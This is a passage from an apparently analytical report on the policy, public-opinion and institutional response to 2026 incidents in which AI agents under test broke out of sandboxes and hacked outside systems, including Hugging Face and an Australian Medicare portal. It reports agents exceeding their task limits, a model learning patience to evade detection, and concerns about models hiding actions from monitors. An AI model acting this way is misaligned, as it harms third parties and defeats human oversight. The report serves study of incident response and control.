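| MONITOR Act, 3 December | Binding | Proposed | Release of advanced models |

Most of the measures in force either predate the attack or concern something else. The main exception is the subpoena, which can establish what happened but does not set any rule for the next test.

### How much of this the incidents caused

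Politicians often say that a recent event proves the need for something they already wanted. The attack can't have inspired the FRONTIER Act's original audits, which were in a draft from June, before the attack. Much of the White House accord probably wasn't a response to it either, since officials were already negotiating voluntary standards. On 21 July, the day OpenAI came forward, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before deployment, so he must have had it ready.

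The parts that look new are more specific. Subramanyam asked for containment rules in August because of the attack, and by November the SAFE AI Act's sponsors wanted tests before internal use. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, also lists two bills that would make developers and operators liable when AI agents hack someone. These are modest additions to much larger proposals, but they address what went wrong. The incidents seem to have influenced what went into the bills more than whether they were introduced.

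The attack also competed for attention with warnings from inside the industry. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and said publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and the heads of several companies called for a slower pace. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, gave both rogue agents and the industry's warnings as reasons to legislate. Limits on the speed of AI progress probably stem more from these warnings than from the attack, since a break-in at Hugging Face doesn't by itself suggest that AI research is moving too fast. But people inside AI companies had been reading about the same incidents, and some may have spoken up because of them. Amodei, however, said that no safety incident had caused Anthropic's six-week delay.

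Anger about data centres was a bigger force in the election. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question didn't separate voters worried about escaping agents from those worried about electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres, and on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that deals partly with their energy costs. No safety bill had received a comparable vote. Some of the new majority's interest in AI is therefore about power prices, and it could fade if prices fell.

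The US government's response to the Nvidia scandal is an uncomfortable comparison. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of a large Nvidia customer was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The customer already faced allegations that it had helped send restricted chips to China. Huang told Congress that he had not known she might be an asset. Within three weeks, the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through overseas data centres, and within four it put the customer on a trade blacklist. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

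The chip scandal led to binding federal rules in less than a month, even though no AI system had misbehaved. The Hugging Face attack had led to none in almost five months. This was partly because the department already had legal power over chip exports, just as it already had the power it used in June to restrict Anthropic's models. No federal agency had similar power over tests inside an AI company. The chip scandal also involved a familiar enemy, and politicians in both parties had already made up their minds about it.

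Some proposals made after the incidents served older goals. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan that would require AI companies to have a public charter and bar companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them. The plan includes government safety tests, but much of it concerns market power, and Jayapal had been trying since 2021 to restrict what large technology companies could own. Senator Kefauver's drug bill benefited from the thalidomide disaster in much the same way.

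### The Hugging Face attack on the eight conditions

The eight conditions in *Warning shots for AI existential risk* offer a more systematic way to judge the attack as a warning. The ratings below are judgements, and a reader could reasonably rate several conditions one step higher or lower.

| Condition | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Met | It happened, and other developers then reported break-ins by their own models. |
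| Timely | Mostly met | The damage was limited, and governments still had time to respond. |
| Visceral | Not met | Nobody died, and the evidence consists largely of logs and messages between agents. |
| Sudden | Partly met | The attack took three days, but details emerged over several months. |
| Unexpected | Partly met | It surprised even Cotra, who studies such risks, but people had discussed AI escapes for years. |
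| Attributed to AI | Met | Hugging Face identified an AI agent from the start, and OpenAI confirmed it. |
| Causes backlash | Partly met | Calls to slow down grew, but OpenAI began releasing a stronger model in September. |
| Response available | Partly met | Legislators had bills on audits ready, but no plan for slowing development had broad support. |

The attack was almost the reverse of the AI-caused pandemic discussed in the same framework. Such a pandemic would be terrifying but hard to trace to AI. In July everyone soon knew that AI agents were responsible, but few people outside the technology industry had any reason to feel threatened. Most voters pay for electricity and have never used Hugging Face, which may be why the House took up the power grid in September.

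The condition on responses may be the easiest to improve before another incident. Obernolte and Trahan's draft was already 269 pages long when the attack came, so Congress had a text to amend and didn't have to start from nothing that autumn. But the draft also led members to focus on audits and reporting rather than on what a company may do with a dangerous model before releasing it.

*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* sets a much higher standard, calling a warning convincing if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development afterwards. The attack fell far short of this. By mid-November the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors. A new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help assess the causes when AI systems malfunction, had just over two dozen members, or about 6% of the House. More members probably sympathise than have signed on to either,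 but the caucus does not aim to stop AI development. It wants to limit AI's dangers while keeping America ahead.

### Which predictions have held

Elmore predicted in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that such events would end in confusion, because people would not see the connection between the harm and AI. People did see it after the Hugging Face attack, because the agents left detailed records, the victim was a technology company that could read the evidence, and OpenAI admitted responsibility. An attack on a hospital or a water company might have none of these advantages, so Elmore could still be right about the next attack.

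Gwern's claim that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw from an event has held up well. Schiff concluded from the summer's events that developers were losing control of their agents, while Trump, who had access to at least as much information, called the larger danger a hoax. The change in attitudes to state laws is the best evidence that an event changed anyone's mind. Trahan proposed overriding those laws in June, but by November she wanted to protect the stronger ones. However, her party had won an election in between and no longer needed to offer Republicans as much, which could also explain the change.

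Yudkowsky and Soares described the response to earlier AI misbehaviour as a shrug. The response this time was stronger. Members of Congress introduced a bill within two days of OpenAI's admission, and more than 20 state attorneys general asked for a law. Yudkowsky's broader expectation that institutions would see alarming events and still fail to respond competently has been more accurate so far. Congress has not passed a law, and the first bill introduced after the attack would not have covered it.

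Five months without a major AI law is only weak evidence that Congress can't act, as were the first two years without limits on gain-of-function research. If a responsive Congress had a 10% chance of passing such a law within five months of an incident, and an unresponsive one had a 2% chance, five months without a law would lower the estimate that Congress is responsive only from 50% to about 48%.

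Grace's view that concern accumulates through argument and many smaller events probably fits the American record best. No single day was decisive, but drafts became more specific between June and December, and Hashim and colleagues remark that vague statements about doing something have become bill text. Grace also doubted that this process would be quick enough for AI, and the strongest bill includes an 18-month delay, which does little to resolve her doubt.

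The evidence is mixed on Krueger's prediction that leaders would act before a disaster once they understood that AI threatened them too. Companies' chief executives signed an accord, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk. Anthropic's six weeks are a small but real sacrifice by people who say they believe in the danger, and they made that sacrifice less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. Trump has not accepted that AI poses this threat, so his refusal to slow down is weak evidence of how a leader who did accept it would behave.

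Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that existing institutions took most of the useful actions. Hugging Face contained the attack with its own defences, a state prosecutor used ordinary legal powers, and in June the Commerce Department restricted two models under export rules written long before those models existed. Their case is weakest on OpenAI's tests, where the attack began. No American regulator had a clear power to inspect the tests when OpenAI restarted them in July, and in December such a power was still only a proposal.

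## Public opinion, expert forecasts and simulation exercises

Congress is more likely to act if voters want it to, so it matters whether the incidents of 2026 changed voters' minds. To find out, a pollster has to ask similar groups the same question before and after July, when the attack on Hugging Face became public. Few polls on AI allow this comparison, and the ones that come closest show changes that are small or have several possible causes.

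### Polls before and after the attack

Since March 2026, Reuters and Ipsos have asked Americans whether AI is having a positive or negative impact on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of 1,277 adults called it negative in a poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36% in August and the highest share so far. Only 11% called it positive, and the other half were unsure or did not answer. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so two polls could differ by about 4 points by chance.

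Both figures also come from after the attack, and the September interviews began days after an Anthropic researcher's resignation and Amodei's call for slower development were in the news. Most respondents (69%) had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown. If the rise is real, those warnings could explain it as well as the attack could.

Concern was already rising before July. Quinnipiac University asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55% of 1,397 adults expected more harm in mid-March, 11 points more than in April 2025. At that rate, about one point a month, the figure would have reached about 61% by September without any incident, so only a larger rise would suggest that the attack had changed public opinion.

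YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Recent events may not explain the whole rise, since three years of other news separate the two polls and YouGov (2025) had already found an increase among Americans as a whole during 2025. But if recent events had persuaded people regardless of their politics, concern should have risen among conservatives too. The difference between the two groups fits Gwern's view that people interpret an event according to what they already believe.

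| Question | Source | Dates | Change | Why it cannot isolate the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society | The Straits Times | August to September 2026 | 36% to 39% | Both polls came after it |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Birnbaum | April 2025 to March 2026 | 44% to 55% | Both polls came before it |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (liberals) | YouGov | 2023 to September 2026 | 42% to 61% | Three years of other news |
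| Concerned about AI ending humanity (conservatives) | YouGov | 2023 to September 2026 | 45% to 44% | Three years of other news |

Combining different pollsters' results to fill the gap can mislead. In January, 59% of voters in a Fox News poll said that AI was moving too quickly (RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In May, 71% of Americans in an Economist/YouGov poll said so (Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026), and in October, 64% did in an AP-NORC poll (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Someone who read these as one series would conclude that people worried less about the speed of AI after AI agents had attacked a company. The results more likely differ because the three pollsters asked different people in different ways.

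Two surveys finished shortly before OpenAI admitted responsibility and can serve as a baseline. Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Its latest interviews, reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), ended on 28 June. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 adults from 16 June to 19 July, finishing two days before the admission. It had already interviewed 1,241 of them in February and March. If it interviews the same people again, it can see which of them changed their minds, without differences between samples affecting the result.

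Pew's older surveys give the best indication of how long a change in opinion can last. In December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. The figure rose to 52% by August 2023 and was still 50% in mid-2025. Demand for insurance after a flood begins to fall much sooner, but people have to keep a past flood in mind, whereas AI kept improving and stayed in the news. People could also try ChatGPT themselves, unlike a break-in at a company most of them had never heard of.

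### Concern and priority

Most respondents in three polls favored more caution about AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies and that 73% are concerned about a possible threat to human survival.

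Many people already held such views before the summer's events, so the events may not explain these figures. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adults around the beginning of April, 75% wanted more regulation of AI and 4% wanted less. When support is already that high, an incident cannot raise it by much. An incident could make people care more about the issue, but a question about support doesn't measure that.

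The answers also depend on the wording. In mid-September, 48% of people in a Politico poll wanted to pause AI development to reduce its risks, and 31% wanted it to continue (The Blaze's *Poll* (2026)). The same week, CBS News and YouGov found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, although most wanted it to slow down (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)). Many thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. A politician could cite the first poll to support a moratorium and the second to oppose one.

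Voters who expect AI to cause human extinction seem hardly more likely than others to treat it as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted in late May and early June. In the survey, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did. AI was therefore a top-two issue for roughly 7% of those who expected extinction (2/27) and about 5% of everyone else (4/73).

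One explanation is that many of these people don't really believe extinction is likely. They can tell a pollster that it is without spending anything, whereas Gallagher's homeowners had to pay for flood insurance. Others may believe it but think their vote can't change the risk. Both groups would give the same answers in a poll. The survey was also conducted before the attack, and AI may have become a higher priority since.

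### The November exit poll

The NBC News exit poll on 3 November is better evidence about priorities, because it asked people what had influenced their vote. According to Crowell & Moring and Lau and colleagues, 56% of voters called AI and data centres either crucial to their vote for Congress (23%) or a major factor in it (33%). But *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, gives the same percentages for data centres alone.

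The question could not separate fear of rogue agents from anger about electricity bills, even if it mentioned both, but other surveys suggest that local harms matter more. In August, researchers asked 1,000 adults about data centres, and 65% opposed having one in their community. When people explained their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry (Talking Points Memo, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 2026). People therefore mentioned local harms about four times as often as distrust. Quinnipiac had also found 65% opposition in March, so there is no sign that the July attack increased it, although the two surveys are not strictly comparable.

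Worries about AI escaping human control are hard to separate from worries about data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good tend to oppose data centres near their homes. Someone who fears for their job or distrusts AI companies can vote against a data centre, but rarely gets to vote on how a company tests its agents. A pollster could separate these worries by asking half of the voters in a survey about AI escaping human control and the other half about data centres, then comparing the answers.

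### Showing people a warning

Unlike polls, experiments can isolate the effect of a message. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants still worried more about the present harms.

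This answers critics who feared that talk of extinction would distract people from existing problems. It also shows that a short message can raise concern. But participants answered soon after reading the headlines, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect would last a month. A headline about a possible catastrophe is also different from news of an incident. To test the effect of a warning shot, researchers could describe the Hugging Face attack to some people but not others, vary whether the account blames the agents or the staff who ran the test, and question everyone again some months later.

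### What experts expect

Experts' forecasts could show whether warnings are likely to lead to a useful response. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one of the few surveys that covered both a danger and its remedy. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems, but fell back to 0.4% if AI models also had better safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory. The experts thought these measures would remove about 90% of the added risk.

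However, most of the experts did not expect AI to do this well on the test until after 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the survey came out. Although they thought an effective response existed, they greatly overestimated how much time people had to put it in place.

Experts have less confidence in governments. In a Pew study published in April 2025, 53% of AI experts and 62% of the public had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively. Some experts may also be poorly prepared to recognise a warning. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do experts disagree on existential risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as power or their own survival. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such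 ideas. This supports Elmore's view that people need some understanding of a risk before they can recognise a warning of it, although people who are already worried may read more about the subject.

In the 2022 discussion of Soares's argument, one participant mentioned a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. That estimate now looks low, since many employees of AI companies called for a slower pace after the summer's incidents.

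A stricter market, Manifold's *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, required a single event to make several major developers sharply change direction at once and put substantially more effort into alignment. Traders on Manifold, who bet with play money, gave this a 16% chance in April 2025 and 18% that December. The Hugging Face attack came close to meeting these criteria, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. But the pauses were short, much of the response focused on security rather than alignment, and later discoveries, not just the attack, contributed to it. The attack probably doesn't meet the criteria if they are read strictly, though "sharply" is open to interpretation.

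### Rehearsing an AI crisis

Simulation exercises let people practise for events that have not happened. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies, mostly American and Chinese, and each round represents about two years. Teams decide which research to fund, what policies to adopt and what to hide from the others. They can also sign agreements, spy on one another or race to build AI that would transform the world. Facilitators work out the consequences, partly by rolling dice.

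Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues describe 43 of these games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Races between the teams were destabilising, and good outcomes usually depended on cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. International agreements often emerged but were hard to keep. Unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game, which gives some support to the hope that an accident would interrupt a race.

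The games are much better evidence about how people bargain than about how often AI goes wrong. The designers decide how dangerous a race is, so an accident in the game is not evidence that a real one is likely. The conclusions also rest on what facilitators remember, not on an experiment in which only some teams faced a crisis. Players also share a building, hear about a crisis at the same time and can negotiate straight afterwards, whereas after the real attack in July, Hugging Face did not know for days whose agent had broken in.

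In *Infinite Potential: Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025), an exercise by the American research organisation RAND, players act as senior US officials after a deadly cyberattack on infrastructure. They do not know at first whether a foreign state, a criminal group or an AI acting on its own is responsible. The answer matters because a threat of retaliation may deter a government but would not stop a runaway AI. The exercise suggests that governments need ways to investigate an AI incident quickly and to talk to rivals while they do so. The new incident channel between the United States and China could help those two governments talk.

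An exercise can also produce a warning that people then ignore. From January to August 2019, American officials rehearsed a flu pandemic that began in China, in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. It exposed shortages of equipment and confusion over who was in charge. The coronavirus arrived months later, leaving officials little time to act, and many of the same problems recurred. Britain had held a similar exercise, Cygnus, in 2016, more than three years before the pandemic, but by mid-2020 officials had completed only eight of its 22 recommendations.

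Players also know that a crisis is coming, so they never face the decision OpenAI's on-call staff had to make in June, whether an unexpected alert is serious. A company could test that judgment better by staging a harmless escape without telling the people on call and seeing how long they took to stop it.

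## Whether institutions can respond before the next systems arrive

A staged escape would show how long the staff on call take to stop an agent. Regulators and legislators take far longer to respond, and AI keeps improving while they work. One option is to slow AI development until people understand its dangers. Economists have tried to work out when this makes sense, and two of their models lead to nearly opposite recommendations.

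### Two models of learning about harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) describes an economy in which every industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may be dangerous. If it is dangerous, a disaster happens at some unknown time, and some of the industries that have switched cannot switch back. The disaster does more damage if the technology has improved more by then. People become a little more confident that the technology is safe with each year that passes without a disaster, however many industries have switched.

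Under these assumptions, the new technology should spread slowly at first and faster later, starting where it could do least damage. In one example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years, the chance that a disaster is still to come has fallen to about 8%:

0.2e^(−1) / (0.2e^(−1) + 0.8) ≈ 0.084

Even so, on the best path the technology takes about 40 years to reach every industry if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because the possible damage grows along with the technology, while a short delay gives up little of the long-run benefit. Private companies would adopt it faster than this because other people bear part of the damage.

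Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover a harm only by using AI, and are more likely to discover it the more they use it. He considers two periods. Full use of AI for one period brings a benefit b. If AI is harmful, which has a chance μ, it also does damage d, which is larger than b. If people can stop after the first period, they should use AI fully from the start when:

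b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

The first two terms are the expected gain or loss in the first period. The third is the benefit in the second period, which people get only if AI proved harmless, since otherwise they stop. They value that period at a fraction δ of the first. Rearranged, the condition is that μ must be below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, apparently by mistake.)

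Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9. If people can't learn from using AI, they should use it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If using it teaches them about the harm and they can stop, the limit rises to 39%, because it can be worth accepting an expected loss in the first period to learn whether to continue in the second.

The next table applies the same numbers to four situations. In the last two, people learn by waiting, and one period of waiting has a 50% chance of exposing a harm.

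| How people learn | Can they stop later? | Best level of use at the start, if the chance of harm is 20% | The same, if it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Yes | Full | Full |
| By using AI | No | About 69% | None |
| By waiting | Yes | Full | None |
| By waiting | No | None | None |

The first row is Gans's argument for speed, and the last is close to Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for delay. The models differ mainly in where knowledge comes from, and this difference matters more when harm is irreversible. Gans also finds that some use can be worthwhile even if it is irreversible and likely to do more harm than good at first. With these numbers, the best level of use is about 47% if the chance of harm is 26%.

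AI in 2026 does not fit either assumption neatly. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so people learned about the danger before customers had used the system, but the test itself harmed another company. Nobody knew about Anthropic's first break-ins for months because nobody had read the records. People found them by reading those records, and more use or more time alone would not have been enough.

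In both models, a quiet period also counts as evidence that AI is safe. If a dangerous AI behaves well until it is strong, as in Bostrom's scenario, using it more will not expose the danger in time, so Gans's argument for speed fails. But society learns nothing by waiting either, unless researchers use the time to find better ways to examine AI.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both by using a technology and by waiting. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company can scale up a technology in each period and changes as evidence arrives. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result when a regulator does not know how the company learns or exactly how the company's interests differ from society's. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the limit later. But the proof assumes a single regulator who can see how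 far the technology has scaled and enforce the cap. No American agency can do that for AI, and a national regulator could not do it for foreign developers.

### Measuring delays in doublings

In the first two models, people who discover a harm respond to it immediately if they can. Real institutions take weeks or years to respond, and one can compare those delays with the speed of AI progress.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days since 2019. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and Anthropic estimated roughly four months in *When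 AI builds itself* (2026). These estimates are uncertain. In March METR corrected its method, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%, and it considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours. At least one model had reached that limit by the spring.

The breach of an Australian government website is a good test case because investigators know most of the dates. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

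| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it | 18 June to 12 August | 55 |
| Until OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare | To 10 September | 29 |
| Until the prime minister's office knew | To 19 September | 9 |
| Until OpenAI answered questions in parliament | To 6 October | 17 |
| Total | | 110 |

OpenAI sent its email to an address for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. At the hearing, the company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised and said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach by itself, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled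 over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

If horizons double every four months (about 122 days), they grow by a factor of 2^0.9, or about 1.9, in 110 days. By the time parliament could question the company, the best models could therefore handle tasks almost twice as long as when the agent broke in.

Laws take longer. The outline of the SAFE AI Act would delay most of its measures for 18 months after it passed. If the first audits came then, the length of tasks AI can do would have doubled 4.5 times, growing about 23-fold. Models that could do 16-hour tasks when the law passed would have been followed by models that could do tasks requiring about nine weeks of full-time work.

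The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Growth in task length over 110 days | Growth over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.4 times | 71 times |
| Four months | 1.9 times | 23 times |
| 196 days | 1.5 times | 7 times |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the auditors would meet systems very different from the ones that legislators had in mind.

But task length is better evidence of how soon a rule or test will be out of date than of how much harm to expect. An AI that can do tasks 23 times as long is not 23 times as dangerous. METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with clear answers, and scores on them measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do. Kwon called the Medicare agent's breach "not super sophisticated", and a less capable agent with the same persistence might have managed it. Danger also depends on what an agent can reach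 and who is monitoring it, and developers can restrict access and improve monitoring within days. Danger could also jump while task length rises smoothly, for example when a model first becomes able to hide its actions from a monitor.

Institutions can also become faster. OpenAI now monitors training in real time, and an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this monitoring allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. OpenAI had taken 84 days to report the Medicare breach.

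### Duties to report

Three sets of rules require or encourage AI developers to report serious incidents quickly.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Mainly death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, other catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
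| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A similar list | 72 hours |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious cybersecurity breach, a death, or other serious harm | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after the developer becomes aware, in that order |

The two American laws are mainly aimed at catastrophes, but most of the lessons of 2026 came from events that did little damage. The Medicare breach injured nobody and exposed no patients' records, so it probably falls outside both laws. The EU code covers cyberattacks, but it is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, and an unreleased model attacking an Australian website is a borderline case under the act.

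A deadline that starts at discovery also does nothing to shorten the longest delay, which is the time before the company discovers the incident. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach within 72 hours of recording it, Australia would have heard after 58 days instead of 84, and 55 of those 58 days passed before OpenAI knew. A company that never looks at its records can't miss such a deadline, so under-reporting is a problem even if every company obeys the law.

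Regulators could require companies to monitor for incidents as well as report them. Searching old records is expensive. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age. It had notified over 100 organisations of incidents. Catching an incident as it happens should cost much less per incident, and the company can also stop the agent. Regulators could then set heavier penalties for failing to monitor than for what the monitoring finds, so that a company would gain nothing by not looking.

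Broad reporting duties can produce too many reports, a problem the United States has already debated for ordinary cyberattacks. A 2022 law requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report substantial attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Industry objected to the scope, the cost and the overlap with other rules. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the final rule was still under review at the White House in November 2026, so more than four years after Congress acted, no company yet had to meet either deadline.

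Suppose a broad rule brings an AI regulator 2,000 reports a year, of which 20 are serious, and its staff can investigate 100. If they choose at random, they will find about one serious case. If a narrow rule brought in only 50 reports, ten of them serious, they could investigate all ten. But they could find about as many under the broad rule by sorting the reports first. If 150 of the 2,000 involve an agent reaching an outside system, and these include 16 of the serious cases, investigating 100 of the 150 would find about 11. The regulator would also still have the other 1,900 or so reports to search when a new kind of failure appeared. Sorting requires companies to describe incidents in the same way, which they don't yet do.

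### A shared definition

On 16 October, three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, published voluntary guidance for companies that train and test advanced agents. The guidance defines a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that breaches the limits of its task or human oversight. It defines a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target.

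The Medicare breach easily fits this definition. OpenAI's discovery in late May that its models were reaching the open internet would have counted as at least a near miss. If OpenAI had shared it with the government and other developers, they would have had about six weeks to check their own tests before the attack on Hugging Face.

The ten recommended practices deal with several of the failures of 2026. Under them, companies should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in a sandbox. They should shut down an agent that misbehaves and pause similar ones. Before restarting, they should check that the new safeguards would have caught the original incident, for instance by replaying it. When they respond to an incident during training, they should avoid making later misbehaviour harder to detect. This was Cotra's worry about Magma, where a large penalty taught the model to be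 patient.

The definition excludes an agent that follows hidden instructions from an attacker, because someone directed it. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects to this exclusion. He adds that the guidance is written for AI developers, although none of the organisations hit by those developers' agents was training or testing such an agent. His company sells security services, but his point is fair, because a hospital that an AI agent breaks into needs to know what to do even if nobody can yet say whether an attacker was involved.

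The guidance is voluntary. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, it carries out a recommendation from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It arrived 15 months after that plan, which is almost four doublings at the four-month rate. Companies may still have reason to follow it. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the definitions to appear in contracts and insurance forms, and the practices to become the standard for judging whether a developer was careful. A company that ignored them might then have trouble defending itself in court.

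### Databases and investigators

People cannot yet look up how many control incidents have occurred. ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents involving AI agents since 2022, but OpenAI alone has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. The Mitiga co-founder counted about 30 accounts that four developers had disclosed between July and October, and thinks the true number is probably over 80. These figures differ partly because one person may count 53 uploads as one incident and another may count them as 53. Public databases also depend on what companies disclose and journalists report, so they contain little about private tests.

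Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a short standard record for each incident or near miss. It would state the agent's task and tools, what the agent did beyond the task, the evidence, who was affected, how people found and stopped the behavior, and the conditions for restarting. It would also separate what investigators observed from what they think the agent intended. Companies could give regulators the technical details and publish only a summary, so that attackers would not get a list of weaknesses. The article suggests shared templates and testing facilities for small developers, who may struggle with the cost.

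Different recipients need different information. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop in May, separates formal reports to a government authority from continuous sharing among developers, researchers and governments, which is meant for learning and prevention. For much the same reason, aviation runs its near-miss system through an agency with no power to punish. If AI developers had only the formal channel, they would probably report only what the law required.

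Independent investigators can correct a company's own account, but only if the evidence still exists. Many organisations delete their security logs after 90 days. On that schedule, Australian investigators would have had six days to save the earliest records when the Medicare notification came on day 84. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini models had breached three companies in May, so some of those victims may have had no logs left to examine. Under the October guidance, developers should preserve logs, model weights and the agent's reasoning, but investigators also need the victim's records, because the agent cannot have written those.

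Agents may also act too quickly for any of these arrangements to work. Participants in NIST's workshop on AI incidents warned that agent failures could unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Reports and investigations can help prevent the next incident, but only automatic shutdown is likely to stop one that lasts minutes.

### Deciding in advance

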